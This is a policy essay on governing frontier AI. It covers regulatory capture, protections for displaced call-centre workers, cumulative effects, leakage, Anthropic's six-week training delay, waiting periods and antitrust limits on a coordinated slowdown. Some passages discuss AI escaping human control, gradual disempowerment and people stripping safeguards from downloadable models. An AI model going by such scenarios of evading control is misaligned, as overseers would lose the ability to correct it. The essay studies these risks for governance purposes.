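David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but companies that make many small custom models for businesses cannot.

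The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules cover every company. A $5 million audit is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. However, Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year in development spending would exempt the firms Sacks describes. Khan raises a stronger version of the objection in response to OpenAI's plan. A start-up would have to pay the full cost when it tried to become a frontier developer, so the rules could protect the existing leaders from new rivals even if they exempted small firms. The government could lower that barrier by paying for the first evaluation.

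Some safety advocates also dispute that small models are harmless, since people can download them and remove their safeguards. If they are right, a high threshold exempts some models that can do harm.

Companies can also capture a regulator without hurting any start-up. OpenAI's plan would have the federal centre develop its tests with the companies it tests, which Khan thinks would leave it open to their influence. Anthropic's June plan took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model, but the FAA missed a fault in Boeing's 737 MAX while relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which a body without the power to stop anything could not have done.

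In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's motives are a poor guide to whether the plan is good, since a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. It matters more who would write the tests and whether anyone outside the industry could challenge the results. An agency with its own testers would depend less on the companies. If outside groups could sue when the agency ignored its own procedure, the public would have the role that Metcalf and colleagues want for it.

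### What the call-centre workers could use

The proposals for frontier models would do little for people who lose their jobs to those models. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan leaves out job losses, along with privacy, discrimination and fraud. The best place for these workers to demand changes may be a forum unrelated to AI.

Under EU law, an employer planning collective redundancies must consult the workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals generally cannot take effect for 30 days. Many European countries also require consultation before an employer introduces important new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools that it had begun piloting before it finished consulting its works council, the body that represents its staff. The council could not veto the tools, but the order gave it time to examine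 them while the company could still change its plans.

These rights depend on where the workers live and cover one employer at a time. The developer could extend them through its licence, which could allow a panel of union representatives, clients and independent members to freeze the agent's share of calls at all 40 firms for 90 days if job losses exceeded 8,000, the top of the forecast range. The 9,000 losses in the example would trigger a freeze. The unions should be parties to the agreement with their own right to enforce it, because otherwise the developer and its clients could agree to delete the clause.

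## Effects that no single company causes

A freeze at the 40 client firms would not bind anyone who buys a similar agent from another developer. Suppose a country has 200,000 call-centre jobs, and 25 developers each sell an agent that eliminates 4,000 of them. Each developer's assessor could truthfully report that the developer's agent eliminated only 2 percent of the jobs, even though the 25 agents together eliminated half.

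The combined effect can also be worse than the sum of the separate effects. The first 4,000 people to lose their jobs can apply to other call centres, but by the time the last 4,000 lose theirs, those call centres are shrinking too. Assessors call this a cumulative effect. Under one definition quoted by IAIA, such effects result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time".

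A study of one project can easily miss effects that no single company causes, because the company doing the study cannot see its rivals' figures or control their plans. Public agencies have the same problem. In the 1990s, decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies could affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

### Cumulative and strategic assessment

Cumulative effects assessment starts with something that could be harmed, such as a fish stock or a town's labour market. The assessor lists the past, present and likely future activities that affect it, then estimates their combined effect and how much more harm it can withstand. Canada has required companies to do this for their projects since 1995, according to Blakley, Noble and MacLean in *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*.

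Assessments of cumulative effects have been poor. Lourdes Cooper and William Sheate examined 50 British environmental statements from 1989 to 2000 and found that 24 mentioned cumulative effects but only nine discussed them. *Shedding light on the dark side*, Broderick and Durning's later review of offshore wind farms, found some improvement, but assessors still used inconsistent terms and did not explain their methods clearly. It is also hard to know what good assessments achieve. According to *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis*, a 2026 preprint on six American projects, few studies have tested whether projects would have turned out differently without one.

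In a strategic environmental assessment, whoever writes the plan for a whole sector or region assesses that plan's effects. The European Union has required these assessments for many public plans since 2004. The British government carried one out in 2009, before it opened more of the seabed to wind farms. The assessment recommended putting most of the new capacity more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, a choice no wind company could have made for the whole industry.

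Strategic assessment works less well if officials start it after settling on a plan. The EU's requirement also does not cover general policies or laws. AI's spread through the economy follows no such plan, but governments could assess the plans they do make, such as those for where to allow data centres or which public services to automate.

### Dividing up a shared limit

A third approach, used in climate policy, is to agree on a total for emissions and give each company a share. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, this carbon budget would last about 12 years.

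The Science Based Targets initiative turns such budgets into targets for companies. Under its simplest method, a company cuts its emissions each year by at least 4.2 percent of their starting level, or 42 percent over ten years. The company can then compare its cuts with the cuts needed to limit warming, not just with its own record or its rivals'.

In 2022 Anders Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies with these targets. Many had bought renewable energy certificates, which make a company's reported electricity look cleaner but probably lead to few new wind or solar farms. With the certificates excluded, the companies' combined emissions from electricity were no longer falling fast enough for the 1.5°C goal. The targets are also voluntary, so companies that adopt them can meet them while total emissions rise.

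A limit works better when a government enforces it, because companies cannot opt out. In 1990 Congress capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, from American power stations and gave each station tradable permits. Annual emissions fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to below the final cap of 8.95 million by 2007, though cheap low-sulphur coal and other rules also helped.

### AI effects that build up

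At least four of AI's social effects build up in this way. One is the concentration of power. A bank that moves its customer service to a leading developer's model is making an ordinary purchase. But if most banks, ministries and newspapers buy from the same three developers, those developers gain an influence over public life that no single contract would give them.

Another such effect is damage to the supply of public information. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer, but nobody else can read it. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to similar sites that the chatbot was less likely to affect. Some of the lost questions were probably trivial, but people and AI models both learn from public answers, and no single user does noticeable harm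 by asking privately.

Job loss across the economy is the effect with the most data. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford published a study of millions of American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The researchers adjusted for events that affected a whole firm, so a company's general troubles could not easily explain the gap.

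Critics suggest that technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring and that higher interest rates hit some occupations harder than others. The Budget Lab at Yale examined the whole American labour market that autumn and found no clear disruption. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived, and the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. Both findings could be right, because a sharp fall among young people in a few occupations barely changes a national total. Both predate the agents of 2026. Neither finding could have been reached by reading companies' assessments one at a time.

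The broadest argument concerns the loss of human skill and influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, organisations that keep relying on people will fall behind, and those that switch to AI will have less reason to care what people want. The changes reinforce one another, for example when companies that employ few people use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

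One objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but vote in large numbers and own a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies whose governments still depend on working people. Critics also point out that if AI systems do what their users want, people could use them to notice the problem and organise against it. This seems to be the strongest objection, though it assumes that people could act together before losing much influence.

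A study at four Polish clinics offers direct evidence that doctors can lose skill when they use AI. After doctors there began using it to spot growths in the bowel, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, and the clinics' patients may have changed. A hospital's assessment of the software would probably measure only how doctors perform while it is running, so it could miss this loss. The loss would matter most if doctors everywhere came to depend on the software and it failed.

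### Is there a quantity to limit?

A shared limit requires a quantity that people can measure, add up and agree on. Tonnes of carbon dioxide meet this requirement, and scientists can relate the total to a temperature. Most of AI's social effects have no agreed quantity. There is no accepted unit for human influence, for example. Officials can count lost jobs, but there is no accepted maximum, partly because people who lose work in one occupation may find it in another.

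AI's emissions fit into an existing budget, but someone still has to add them up. When a developer releases an open model, other people make thousands of modified versions, and hardly any of these developers report how much energy they use. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the energy, carbon and water used for each version and publishing the totals. It estimates that the modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 together took between half and three times as much computing as the original, which took 7.7 million chip-hours.

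That range looks too high for the 146 versions researchers have documented. Even at 500 chip-hours each, the top of the range that Raza and colleagues give, they would total 73,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of the original's total. The estimate can be right only if there are thousands of undocumented versions. This uncertainty is a reason to collect the figures.

Computing power is the best candidate for a limit on the pace of AI, because inspectors could meter it and only a few companies make the chips. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, want to cap how much of it companies use for AI research. But better methods get more out of the same computing power. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much progress after three years, so officials would have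 to keep lowering it. There is also no scientific estimate of how much would be safe.

### Leakage

Without a shared limit, a company that holds back may find that its rivals do the harm instead. Economists call the share of the avoided harm that reappears elsewhere leakage:

*net benefit = avoided harm × (1 − leakage)*

Suppose the developer of the customer-service agent limits it to night calls, which spares 1,000 jobs. If rivals then sell agents that eliminate 800 of those jobs anyway, leakage is 80 percent and the limit has prevented 200 job losses.

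Leakage varies widely. Around 1990 the US government sharply reduced logging in the federal forests of the Pacific Northwest, largely to protect the northern spotted owl. The economists David Wear and Brian Murray estimated that forests elsewhere in the United States and Canada replaced about 84 percent of the lost timber. By contrast, a 2012 comparison of 12 economic models put average leakage at about 12 percent if a group of mostly rich countries cut their carbon emissions and other countries did not. It is easier to buy the same timber from another forest than to replace a power station or cement works with one abroad.

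For AI, leakage should be high where rivals' products are close substitutes, as with job losses, and close to zero for harms to the developer's own users. If the developer deletes callers' medical details, a data breach at the developer cannot expose them, whatever its rivals do.

The formula leaves out delay. If rivals need three months to replace the agent, the 800 workers who eventually lose their jobs get three more months of pay and more time to look for other work. Leakage can also exceed 100 percent if the company that steps in does more damage than the one that held back would have done.

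### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a test of restraint by one company. The delay moves pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

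The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Even so, most of the benefit is lost before any rival reacts.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei proposed for new frontier models. The table compares the 14-day period with waiting periods of other lengths.

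| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

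The figures for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it recurs with every new model, but the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm that model.

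Amodei had written in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but none of these measures would add nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

Readers also disagreed about what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. METR's staff inside the company might be able to settle the question by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision.

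### The case for restraint by one company

The delay is only part of what Anthropic hopes to gain. If it uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved, people who use or encounter that model will be safer, even if rivals catch up quickly.

Amodei also believes that good practice spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If the developer's night-calls limit avoided 1,000 job losses, and rivals copied it and avoided another 500, the total would be 1,500 and leakage would be minus 50 percent.

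His evidence is mostly his own experience. OpenAI announced outside assessors about a month after Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, but the White House accord of September had encouraged the whole industry to bring in evaluators. The accord could explain OpenAI's announcement as well as Anthropic's example could. Companies can also copy bad practice, and OpenAI's framework allows this when a rival drops its safeguards.

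Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but its lead also speeds up the field. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News.

Stopping alone could also increase the overall risk. Another commenter imagined a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. By stopping, it would replace a 20 percent risk of disaster with a 40 percent risk, so leakage would be 200 percent and the net benefit would be negative. The reasoning is valid, but every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all race.

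### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. If the leaders fear a disaster enough, their problem may be easier to solve, because each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Reliable inspection might then be enough, without heavy penalties.

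Employees of the leading companies asked for something like this in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, because competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It did not call for a pause. One signatory added that this would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

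Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

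American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, but not from making similar decisions separately. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the public replies amounted to a commitment, which may be difficult, especially because the companies kept releasing models. The suit could still discourage the detailed talks that a real slowdown would need. Its lead lawyer objects to letting private agreements between profit-making companies control AI safety, not to slowing down itself, and the plaintiffs do not oppose asking the government for rules.

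Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

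Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for instance, can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

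Guidance seems enough for sharing test results or warning rivals about a fault, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement on how fast to develop AI, because such an agreement deliberately limits competition. Likewise, in the call-centre case, all 25 developers would probably break the law if they privately agreed to sell no agents for daytime calls, even to protect workers, though a legislature could openly impose the same limit.

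### Assessing the whole sector

A government can require information from every company and apply the same rule to all of them, which greatly reduces leakage within its borders. American officials have already slowed some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its abilities. But the officials acted on one model at a time, so their approach has the same weakness as project assessment.

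The White House accord covers more of the industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and describes a one-page document calling for four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Because the companies police themselves, nobody is required to assess their combined effects.

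National rules have limited reach. The proposed government power to block training, for example, would not cover models trained abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. His group's plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also wants coordination with China, but considers a pause infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

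They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, which nobody can yet measure. The United States might manage alone if one more year is enough, but not if it takes ten. Preparing for an agreement makes sense either way, because governments would need time to learn how to verify one and can do that before deciding whether to slow down.

A country can address job losses without waiting for an international agreement. Its labour ministry could study the combined effect of all AI customer-service agents once a year, using payroll records from employers and call volumes from every developer. It could then see whether dismissed workers were finding other jobs, and set aside money for retraining or wage insurance in the towns where they were not. Some of the work would still move abroad, so the ministry should record that work separately from work the agents had taken over.
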